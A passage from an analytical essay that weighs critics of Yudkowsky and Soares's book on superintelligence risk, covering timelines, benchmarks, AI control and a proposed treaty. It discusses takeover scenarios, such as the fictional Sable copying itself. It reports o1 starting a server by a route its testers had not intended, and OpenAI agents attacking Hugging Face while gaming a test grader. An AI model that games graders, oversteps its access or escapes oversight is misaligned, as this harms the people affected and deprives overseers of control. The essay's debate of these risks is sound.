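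His central complaint still stands. He quotes passages where the authors promise that somebody will work out the missing steps. They write on page 39 that humanity doesn't need to understand intelligence to grow it. They say researchers "will probably surmount" any remaining obstacles because "They're pretty good at that". Or AI systems will do it, once they are good enough at AI research to start what the authors call an intelligence explosion, in which each system builds a smarter one. Yet they also describe o1, one of the more advanced models of its time, as shallow in some important sense compared with a twelve-year-old.

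These passages are consistent, although Davies thinks they contradict each other. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, and evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. The intelligence explosion isn't circular either, because it could start with machines that are good at AI research but still well short of superintelligence. Davies has found, however, that the book's case for Reachable is an argument from past success. Machines once couldn't draw, talk or write code, and now they can. Kraus, in Lawfare, argues similarly on the book's behalf that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets all once seemed unattainable, yet physics permitted them.

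That list contains only things that worked. Physics also permits nuclear fusion power stations, which engineers have been promising for half a century. Past success is decent evidence that researchers will overcome some obstacles, but it doesn't show how many are left. The book gives no account of the route from a chatbot to a superintelligence.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, goes further and says the leading companies are not on any such route. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he responded to Anthropic employees who had said in September 2026 that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people. He first argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". He had earlier written in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that he would worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinced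 him that we were close to cloning dinosaurs.

Yudkowsky and Newport can agree that AI may need another breakthrough to surpass humans, but they disagree about how soon somebody will make it. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on Davies's post, quotes a December 2022 message in which Yudkowsky guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky said that something smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away, which he called a wild guess. The transformer is the design behind today's language models.

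The book's title claim covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". If Newport is right that those techniques can't produce superintelligence, the claim doesn't apply to any machine that people might actually build, though that wouldn't make it false. Bouchard makes the related argument that whether AGI would be safe, and how hard it would be to align, depends on how people build it, so a writer can't be sure of the danger while setting that question aside.

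The word "remotely" partly protects Yudkowsky and Soares from this objection. They worry about current techniques because engineers grow AI systems through training and don't choose the goals that result. A future design could differ from a transformer in every technical detail and still end up with goals nobody chose. To show that the title claim doesn't apply, a skeptic would have to argue that superintelligence needs a design whose goals people can specify or read. Neither Newport's dinosaur analogy nor Davies's argument about correlations supports that.

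### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, make the most developed version of this objection, and their argument doesn't require machines to be stupid. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Samuel summarises their view that society will adapt to AI so long as researchers study how to make it safe and governments regulate it properly.

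Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly even when its abilities improve fast. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and then hospitals, factories and government offices have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their factories. People usually adopt new tools even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If AI follows this pattern, people will see many small failures before they rely on it for anything vital, which counts against Irreversible.

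But the argument from slow diffusion holds only while AI systems remain tools that people choose to use. It doesn't apply to a system that has started acting for itself, such as Sable in the book's story, which copies itself onto other computers without anyone choosing to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Much of humanity's power comes from tools, written knowledge and institutions that took centuries to build, and a clever machine wouldn't automatically control any of them. Its opponents could also use AI. They therefore reject Overpowers, as Kraus does when he argues that a rogue AI would face a world full of other capable systems. The book's example of a cavalry regiment meeting a modern army supports the distinction, perhaps better than Yudkowsky and Soares realized. Modern soldiers win because of two centuries of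 accumulated industry, not because they are cleverer than the soldiers of 1825. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence could build up the equivalent very quickly, but the speed would depend on factories and experiments as much as on thinking.

The last part of the case is that people can control an AI system by limiting what it can access, monitoring what it does and auditing the results, much as a bank does with employees it doesn't entirely trust. If the control is good enough, we could survive a system that doesn't share our values, so Unaligned could be true and the title claim could still be false.

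In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz offers a reason to doubt that people will keep control. He notes that Sable has to work hard to take over, whereas in reality "we will probably put it in charge ourselves". If firms that delegate decisions to AI outcompete firms that don't, people may gradually lose control without AI having to seize it. That prediction conflicts directly with slow diffusion, and people can check it over time by watching how much authority companies hand over to AI.

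The disagreement is narrower than it seems. The book's definition of superintelligence includes being far better than any person at almost every steering problem, such as getting past a guard or acquiring a factory. That definition already includes much of the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep separate from intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is most convincing as a claim that AI will not become that capable, or at least not before people have had long practice managing less capable systems.

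### What doubt about timing changes

Alexander Herwix, who also commented on Davies's post, accused him of attacking a straw man, since the book's title makes a conditional claim. He added that a book against building superintelligence would look odd if it supplied a template for building it.

Bouchard replied to Herwix that the book's purpose is to argue for a moratorium. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be asking for one if they thought there was an extremely low chance of AGI in the next few decades, so Davies was entitled to attack their reasons for expecting AGI in that time. Both of Davies's commenters are right, because Herwix is defending the claim in the book's title and Bouchard is talking about the moratorium.

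Yudkowsky and Soares can't answer Bouchard's point by saying that they take no view on timing. In the online supplement, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they do claim no special knowledge, and say that it may take another ten years or that a breakthrough may come tomorrow. But the printed book says on page 5 that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and on page 204 that ten years is not a lot of time to prepare, "even if we're lucky enough to have that long". Gary Marcus's review gave the book's first premise as the claim that superintelligence will inevitably come, which Zvi corrected to "a real possibility that could happen soon". Zvi's version is easier to defend, but Marcus's is closer to the book's wording on this point.

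The case for a ban depends partly on timing. Bouchard says that a moratorium makes sense only if the probability is high and the timeline short, which is too strict. Someone who saw a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within twenty years, and a 50 percent chance that it would then kill everyone, would put the chance of extinction in that time at 5 percent. Most people would want their governments to act on that. But a ban also has downsides that grow every year it lasts. If superintelligence is fifty years off, a ban that starts now gives up decades of whatever benefits the forbidden research would have brought, and governments could instead fund safety research, monitor the leading companies and keep a treaty in reserve.

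MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that people are bad at predicting when breakthroughs will happen. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. By contrast, people have been predicting for fifty years that fusion power is twenty years away. MIRI concludes that policymakers who want to prevent superintelligence will have to act before anyone knows how long they have.

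The Wrights' story is a reason to hurry, but fusion is a reason not to, so MIRI's conclusion requires the further assumption that no clear and timely warning will come. Newport assumes there will be one when he says he will think about paddocks once dinosaurs are close. Both positions are reasonable given their assumptions, and the choice between them depends on whether people have tended to see AI's improvements coming.

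Timing also affects the title claim's other condition, that people build superintelligence with something like the present understanding of AI. Steven Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe alignment is impossible, and think that people could solve it with enough trial and error. The longer superintelligence takes, the more likely it is that understanding will have improved so much that the condition no longer holds. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris likes the first two parts of the book but expects important changes in the world before somebody builds superintelligence, which might decide whether everyone dies. Zvi complains that he doesn't see Shlegeris say which changes, and the complaint is fair because extra years help only if somebody uses them for safety.

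### Measurements and forecasts since the book

AI models have improved quickly on researchers' tests since the book came out. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people need to do the task, and most of the tasks are in software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, more than four times as long.

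METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the newer figure shows that the model reached the top of the scale but not how far past it the model might go. The GPT-5 figure also predates a correction that lowered recent scores by up to 20 percent, and applying that correction would make the rise look slightly steeper. When Newport made his remark about dinosaurs, he also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations consistently. METR's figures show that models can now do more than basic demonstrations, but his point about consistency is harder to dismiss, because a model that succeeds half the time at a two-day programming task also fails half the time.

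Another test bears more directly on Davies. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts players into small games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50 percent when the test was released in March. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 percent. Both scores count only runs with a standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed, but that score isn't comparable with the March one.

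Davies argued that success at chess and text is no evidence that AI can solve problems without clear methods or goals. These games are simple and far less messy than a laboratory, but a player has to work out both the method and the goal. A rise from almost nothing to well over half in six months is hard to explain if the machines can only repeat frequent combinations. It is also the kind of sudden change Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind when they wrote that in 2021 ChatGPT-level AI looked decades away. Even so, the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

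Experts who work in the field or make forecasts for a living mostly expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of them in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median year for AGI as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 percent. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Half of 80 percent suggests roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying medians is imprecise.

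A skeptic can cite that forecast against Soares's view that a child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school, but it gives much less support to the view that superintelligence is a fairy tale. The survey also predates Astra, and the institute has said elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* in early 2026 that predictions of imminent AGI had always seemed to him "widely off the mark". Yet in his review of the book, he accepted that superintelligence might come relatively soon.

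The best recent evidence for the skeptics concerns AI research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while scores on other tests were rising. Real research is closer than any puzzle to the work an AI would have to do to build its successor. If Naam is right, the feedback loop that could compress a decade of progress into a year had not started by September 2026. The case for an immediate ban would then have to rest on ordinary progress, or on the chance that the loop will start with little warning.

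## Reason magazine's case that prediction is not action and that a ban would be worse

Neil Chilson reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine Reason in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), which appeared online on 31 January 2026 and in print in the February/March issue. He thinks a machine can be brilliant at predicting the world without acting in it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hide this difference inside their definition of intelligence. He also thinks their ban would be authoritarian. His argument doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

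Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. He has written a book on leadership in complex systems, which may explain why his review emphasizes markets and ecosystems. No safety researcher appears to have answered him directly. The closest thing to a reply is the book's online supplement, part of which he had already read and tried to rebut.

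### The definition of intelligence

Chilson objects that defining intelligence as prediction and steering conflates understanding with acting. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict your commute but can't drive the car or clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, a way to act on the world, and persistent goals. He argues that if intelligence includes steering by definition, every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent by definition. This makes the alignment problem "a tautology" rather than a hypothesis about how certain machines might behave.

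He is right that the definition includes agency. A version of Google Maps that predicted everything perfectly but did nothing would not be a superintelligence in the book's sense, so the title claim wouldn't cover it. But meeting the definition doesn't make an agent dangerous. Stockfish steers chess games without endangering anyone, and an AI that steered superbly toward human flourishing would meet the definition as well as one that didn't. The alarming part of the title claim comes from Unaligned, Overpowers and Irreversible, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for separately.

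They also keep the two abilities further apart than Chilson suggests. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they explain the difference by asking how an engineer could score each one. Suppose a system thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky will be blue and a 20 percent chance that it will be grey. If the engineer rewards it with whatever probability it gave to the right answer, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a claim to be 100 percent sure of blue earns 0.8. Training would teach the system to bluff. (The supplement gives the honest score as 0.64, which leaves out the grey days, but the conclusion is the same.)

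If the engineer instead rewards it with the natural logarithm of that probability, an honest forecast scores best. A forecast of 80 percent averages about −0.50, a forecast of 90 percent averages about −0.54, and a forecast of 100 percent brings an infinite penalty on the first grey day. Good predictors therefore converge, because they are all checked against the same weather.

Nobody has an equivalent rule for where a machine should steer. The supplement cites a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues outcomes without wasting resources behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which measures how much it wants each outcome. Experience can correct the probabilities, but it can't correct the utility function in the same way. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled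 and want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that making an AI more capable improves its predictions without bringing its goals any closer to ours.

That inference is a hypothesis about how machines behave, which Chilson says is missing. It isn't true by definition, and a reader can dispute it. For example, companies do grade their models on good conduct, and the grading might work better than the authors expect.

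The book's argument leaves open the possibility of a machine that predicts very well but has no goals. People could use it to design drugs or forecast harvests without worrying about its aims. Piper pointed to the same gap in the book, and Chilson thinks we already have such machines.

### How AI agents get their plans

Chilson writes that large language models "are prediction without steering". In his view, they match patterns, do not optimize toward goals, and cannot act in the world.

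Some work on AI safety partly supports him. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a proposal for building AI that accepts correction from people, holds that models trained only to predict don't seem to pursue goals of their own. Such a model can write a scheming character's moves because they come next in the story, without scheming itself. The proposal works only if engineers can make sure that the model doesn't develop its own goals.

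But in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Chilson's description fits early models such as GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, which were trained only to match text from the web. Companies now add reinforcement learning, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model according to how well it does at a task. In the page's example, ChatGPT may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word but will often write a different punchline, because its training discouraged swearing. Its output is therefore no longer simply its best guess at what a person would have written.

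The effect is larger when the tasks are long. Suppose engineers give a model a faulty program and a set of tests, and let it try to repair the program ten times. In each attempt it may read files, run commands, hit errors and change course over hundreds of steps. Three attempts pass the tests. GRPO, a training method mentioned elsewhere in the supplement, compares each attempt with the group average. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.3, so each successful attempt scores +0.7 and each failed one −0.3, before some rescaling. GRPO then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If double-checking its work or trying another approach when the obvious one fails helps the model pass, training strengthens those habits without anyone having to tell the model to adopt them.

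Chilson's review is most clearly wrong about agents. He says that the parts of an AI agent that set goals, plan and execute "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques", so they are "crafted, not grown". An agent does include an ordinary program, often called a harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Programmers write the harness, can read it, and can use it to restrict what the model may access. A person usually sets the overall goal. But the model plans how to reach it and chooses smaller goals along the way, and nobody wrote the model's weights. OpenAI's o1, for example, started the server that its testers had left off, though no programmer had written that step.

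It is hard to describe o1 as unable to act in the world, or its plan as crafted by engineers. The episode is weaker evidence for Unaligned, because the model was still pursuing the goal its testers had set. But it reached that goal by a route they hadn't intended, which resembles the book's account of how trouble starts.

### The weather model

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if companies trained models only to predict, the models would have to steer to predict very well. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires a new theory of physics, and developing one means designing an experiment, building it, and changing plans if the magnets turn out to be too weak. They count even choosing what to think about next as a small act of steering.

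Chilson replies that this shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still can't control the weather.

That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the model to control the weather. A forecasting system allowed to run any experiment might order balloons over the Pacific, book time on a supercomputer and persuade a space agency to move a satellite. It would then be steering people and budgets, and its makers would want to know how it behaved when somebody refused. Chilson also concedes that some predictions are out of reach for a machine that can't act, which gives anyone who wants those predictions a reason to build one that can.

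Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from small acts of steering to large ones. Stockfish allocates more search time to some lines of play than others, but it has never tried to acquire more hardware. A good predictor must organize its own calculations, but that doesn't show how far its plans will extend beyond them. The supplement gives a better answer to Chilson, which is that the question is moot because companies now train models to complete tasks.

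### Markets and farms

Chilson also points out that markets meet the book's definition of intelligence. Prices predict scarcity and steer resources to the people who value them most. Nobody designed markets or fully understands them, so they are as "grown" as any language model, and they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe.

The supplement partly supports his view. It uses the stock market as an example of a good predictor in a narrow field. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by betting on Bank of America when its price was low, but that was one company among thousands, and almost nobody can predict the prices of most of them better than the market does.

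Markets are a poor guide to superintelligence, though, because they produce whatever customers will pay for, and the customers are people. Anything that can't pay fares less well. Competing fleets fished the cod off Newfoundland almost to nothing, without any ill will towards cod. So markets are good evidence that a powerful process can serve people with nobody in charge, provided that it depends on people at every step, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a machine that doesn't depend on them.

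Chilson's broader complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse not understanding something with not controlling it. Farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry, and societies grow institutions in much the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ignorance is always dangerous. But farmers who survived a bad harvest could learn from it and plant again. The farming example doesn't show whether people could try again after a failure with superintelligence, which is the subject of the subclaim Irreversible.

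### The limits of prediction

Chilson's best argument is about complex systems. If an AI must experiment in order to predict, he says, it has to interact with a world that reacts to what it does. Traders change their behaviour when somebody intervenes in a market, societies reorganize, and ecosystems adapt. The AI would be in a game with many players, under deep uncertainty, instead of solving a problem on its own.

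He adds that many such systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run or to simulate every step. A superintelligence, he argues, would face the same uncertainty that defeats human planners, "just with more computational resources to waste on unsolvable problems".

More intelligence may improve forecasts less than one would expect. In some weather models, the error in a forecast doubles roughly every two days. At that rate, measuring today's conditions twice as accurately extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about twenty, because a thousand is about ten doublings. If politics and markets are anything like this, a mind far better than ours might predict them only slightly further ahead.

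OpenAI's test of o1 doesn't refute this point, because passing a computer security test doesn't show that a model could steer an economy. Software is much more predictable than a society, and an attacker who fails can often try again.

Still, an AI could win without forecasting very far. Stockfish can't calculate a whole chess game in advance, but it wins because it calculates further ahead than its opponent. Health workers eradicated smallpox without a model of society by looking for cases, vaccinating the people nearby, and changing their methods when something didn't work. A superintelligence could adjust in the same way, and the people trying to stop it would face the same uncertainty while thinking more slowly. It is also easier to wreck a complex system than to manage one, just as a lake can be drained without understanding its ecology.

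Wrecking things wouldn't be enough, however, because the AI would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares unintentionally support Chilson's point in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, where they argue that a ban is practical because advanced chips are so hard to make. Only a few firms, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, can produce them, and these firms need a key 200-ton machine made by one Dutch company, ASML. Yudkowsky and Soares expect copying this supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade.

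An AI that killed everyone next week would be left with all of that and nobody to run it. It could wait and let people help it build robots and factories, or find a way to do in months what they think would take a country ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence could manage either. But waiting would give people more time to notice, and hurrying would mean getting physical experiments and construction right at great speed. Complexity doesn't make people safe, but it makes the AI's victory less of an "easy call" than the book says. Gary Marcus argues separately that people might win an open conflict, and Kraus, in Lawfare, also leaves the outcome of such a conflict undecided.

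### What the ban would do

The book's proposal has three parts, which both Chilson and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, set out in their reviews:

- An international authority would monitor any group of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.
- Publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques would become illegal.
- Countries would stop rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war.

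The limit of eight chips is less strict than it sounds. It applies to data centre chips such as Nvidia's H100, which cost about $30,000 each in mid-2025, so eight cost about $240,000. People could own more than eight, but only with oversight.

The authors give the details in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and they warn that the numbers are guesses. The draft doubles the limit to 16 H100s or their equivalent. Owners of anything larger would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors from a new International Superintelligence Agency. The draft would also forbid training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total and require countries to report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> in advance. It would not restrict smaller runs.

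Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate they would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the cap, so an owner of unmonitored chips could run small experiments but not quickly train a large model. Most estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, well above the cap.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) keeps this design, with one threshold for monitoring training runs and another for prohibiting them, and presents it as a successor to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

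### Is it authoritarian?

Chilson calls all this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". In his view, a complete ban on research into a useful general technology, enforced by militarized international bodies, would put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

He describes the scope of the ban fairly enough. The authors write that, because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", probably for decades. The draft would still allow small training runs, and the new agency could permit larger ones for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

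He is less fair about what people would lose. He mentions the health and productivity benefits that AI already brings, but companies could keep running existing systems such as ChatGPT on monitored chips. The main loss would be the better systems that nobody was allowed to build. That loss could be enormous and would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the patients those systems would have cured.

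In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, the authors respond that governments already regulate a vast number of things and have banned dangerous technologies before. Nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, they say, and one more restricted technology would be "a drop in the bucket". They don't want a low bar for state intervention, but they think superintelligence clears any reasonable bar.

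This makes their proposal sound milder than their draft treaty is. Under the treaty, countries would have to stop people from teaching banned research as well as publishing it. To check compliance, the agency could monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work in restricted fields. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits immediately and keep them in place for thirty days before needing the executive council's agreement. Chemical weapons inspectors have strong powers too, but fewer people work in fields close to nerve gas than in the ordinary computer science close to AI research.

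In the draft, the agency inspects and individual countries use force, so there are no "militarized international bodies" of the kind Chilson describes. "Casual" is also the wrong word, because the draft places real restraints on the use of force. Except in emergencies, countries would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack would have to be "necessary and proportionate", and the attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

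Two clauses in the draft treaty are more worrying together. One permits force against activities aimed at building superintelligence. Under the other, any AI development that breaks the training limits without permission is assumed to have that aim. A hospital group that secretly trained an oversized model to read scans would therefore legally count as trying to build a superintelligence. Bombing it would presumably fail the proportionality test, but the attacking country would judge that first, and the agency's council would review the decision afterwards.

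Transformer's reviewer is more sympathetic, calling the remedies draconian but completely understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The reviewer faults them for describing the remedies "in the most shocking way possible". Instead of talking about bombing data centres, the reviewer argues, they could have pointed out that all international agreements rest implicitly on the threat of military force.

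This is good advice about presentation, but it makes the proposal seem more ordinary than it is. Most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that treaty gave nobody the right to bomb them for building nuclear weapons. The draft AI treaty would authorize force against countries that refused to join or that left. Countries have carried out similar attacks before, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but they don't usually write them into a treaty in advance.

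Several people who share the authors' fears also dislike the proposal. Collier calls the plan to monitor chips draconian and argues that different accounts of how AI might take over call for different policies. According to Zvi, Buck Shlegeris would tell readers to skip the book's third part. He prefers smaller measures that would use the years before superintelligence to reduce the danger.

Zvi doesn't endorse the ban either, but he defends Yudkowsky and Soares for proposing it. "That's what they think is necessary," he writes, "so they should say so." He was answering critics who said that such an extreme request distracts from more achievable ones. The blog Nomads Vagabonds had argued that people who are truly alarmed should compromise and ask only for what politicians might grant, since even a 1 percent reduction in risk is worth having. Zvi replies that this makes sense only if the smaller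 measures would do some good. He thinks they would, and says that people who agree with him should ask for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the smaller measures would make almost no difference, so they would gain very little by compromising.

That is a fair defence of their honesty, but it doesn't show that the ban is a good idea. That depends on how likely the title claim is, and some parts of the ban require more confidence in it than others. Suppose an airstrike on a data centre has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. Somebody who is 95 percent sure that the data centre would otherwise produce a machine that kills everyone will accept that risk. If they put the chance at only 5 percent, they would be risking one disaster to prevent another that is about as likely, although a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Inspecting large clusters of chips is much easier to justify,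 because inspections do little harm if the fear is mistaken.

Yudkowsky and Soares note in the draft treaty that countries might prefer to begin with steps that keep a shutdown possible without yet imposing one. They advise against this because they doubt the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. Chilson wants governments to deal with cybersecurity and misuse, and a register of large chip clusters could help with both even if he is right about superintelligence.

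## Gary Marcus's case that doom is possible but far from certain

Gary Marcus thinks as little of today's language models as Chilson does, but he wants governments to worry much more about AI. In notes he drafted in the summer of 2025, Marcus complained that the models still failed to tell the time, count letters and follow the rules of chess. A $55 Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, could beat a billion-dollar model at chess. He wrote that forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years didn't pass "the sniff test". But he thinks even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare.

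Marcus took a similar position in his review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" for The Times Literary Supplement. He announced the review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, while The New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth was somewhere in between.

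### How much of the book Marcus accepts

Zvi answered the review at length and reproduced the list of points on which Marcus agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares:

- AI might go rogue, and nobody can rule that out.
- Nobody has a solution to the alignment problem.
- Finding one is really important.
- Finding one is also really hard.
- Superintelligence might come relatively soon, and it could be dangerous.
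- It could have larger consequences than any other trend.
- Governments should be more concerned than they are.
- The short-term benefits of AI, for example to productivity, may not be worth the long-term risks.

Zvi thinks these are all clearly true and should be uncontroversial. Becker and Davies would reject several of them. Anyone who believes the last one has already given up the most common reason for opposing a slowdown.

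Marcus calls the book deeply flawed and disagrees with its title, saying that none of his eight points means that everyone literally dies. Zvi partly agrees, conceding in the same post that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. The two men mostly disagree about how likely the disaster is, and a good deal of that disagreement depends on how each of them words the argument.

### Two versions of the premises

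Marcus reduces the book to three premises, and Zvi rewrites all three.

| Premise | Marcus's version | Zvi's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence will inevitably come, and will inevitably be smarter than us. | Superintelligence is a real possibility and could come soon. |
| 2 | Any AI smarter than any human will inevitably try to eliminate all humans. | A sufficiently superintelligent AI, built with anything like current techniques, will in effect maximize some goal and rearrange atoms to that end, and people are unlikely to survive this. |
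| 3 | People can do nothing to stop the threat except not build superintelligence. | Once such an AI exists, if its makers got it wrong, it will be too late to stop it, so for now nobody should build one. |

Marcus's version is easy to refute because it includes the word "inevitably", so a critic needs only one plausible way for things to turn out differently. Zvi's second premise allows for exceptions, so a critic would have to show that people would probably survive.

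Neither Marcus's summary nor Zvi's correction matches the book exactly. "Inevitably" is too strong for the first premise, because the title claim is conditional and Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban could still stop anyone from building superintelligence, though they expect that without one somebody eventually will. On the second premise, Zvi is right about what the AI wants, but Marcus is closer on how sure Yudkowsky and Soares are, since they write that everyone "will die" and that a good match between an AI's goals and ours is "vanishingly unlikely". Zvi therefore improves the book's argument as well as correcting Marcus's summary of it. Marcus was entitled to attack the book's confidence, given how confident its title is.

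The two versions also cover different machines. Marcus's second premise applies even to an AI only slightly smarter than the cleverest person, so a single peaceful AI of that kind would refute it. Zvi's applies only to a "sufficiently" superintelligent AI, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean but harder to refute. Nobody can say beforehand how much intelligence is sufficient, so a defender can always say that any AIs that behaved well weren't yet capable enough to count.

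Zvi adds the condition "if we messed up" to the third premise, which allows that AI's makers might get it right. Marcus wished the book had said more about how they could, by exploring alternatives to language models and machines with axioms such as avoiding harm to humans. Zvi considers this beyond the book's scope, and says that people would probably have to stop racing ahead with language models before they could seriously pursue anything else. He also says that axioms are known not to work, and that Isaac Asimov's robot stories were about this problem. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot that must not hurt people tells them whatever they want to hear, and the lies end up hurting them.

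The short story shows why such rules are hard to write, though it can't prove that they must fail. Somebody has to define "harm" in a way that still works in situations nobody foresaw. Marcus could fairly answer that an AI whose engineers had written its rules explicitly would not be a product of current techniques. The claim in the book's title then wouldn't cover it, and his suggestion would be a proposal for what to do rather than an objection to the book.

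Marcus is undecided about how close AGI is. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he discussed an unreleased OpenAI system that had produced a large batch of new mathematical results. He wrote that it could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software that would be no help outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had said too little for anyone to tell which.

### Malice and indifference

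Marcus argues against the second premise by saying that existing AIs have shown no malice. Zvi replies that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be indifferent to humans rather than malicious, just as people who clear forests for the land are indifferent to the orangutans living there.

Both sides therefore expect today's systems to be free of malice, so finding that they are tells a reader nothing about who is right.

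Zvi also argues that indifference has been harmless so far because past systems were weak. Suppose a city asks a program to cut its electricity use. If the program controls only the street lights, the best it can do is dim them. If it controls everything, the best way to cut electricity use is to have no residents. Past systems were too weak to carry out solutions of the second kind.

One incident from 2026 fits this account better than Marcus's. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents mounted a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to trick the automated grader of a security test. The agents didn't need any ill will toward Hugging Face, because the harm was a by-product of their attempt to trick the grader. It is a small example, since nobody died and the goal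 came from a test that OpenAI was running.

Getting from indifference to extinction takes a further assumption. Zvi says that if a machine has enough power, the best solution for almost any goal is very unlikely to include people. This is plausible if the machine pursues the goal without limit, but less so if the goal has a natural end, such as filling a warehouse with 10,000 boxes, or if the machine has many goals and some involve us.

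An indifferent machine might also need people to make its chips. One commenter on Zvi's post objected to the usual comparison with ants, which people step on without noticing. He wrote that we would care about ants if our minds ran on anthills. He accepts that people might lose control, but he thinks a superintelligence would keep us on its side with bread and circuses. Its dependence on people would protect us only until machines could run the factories themselves.

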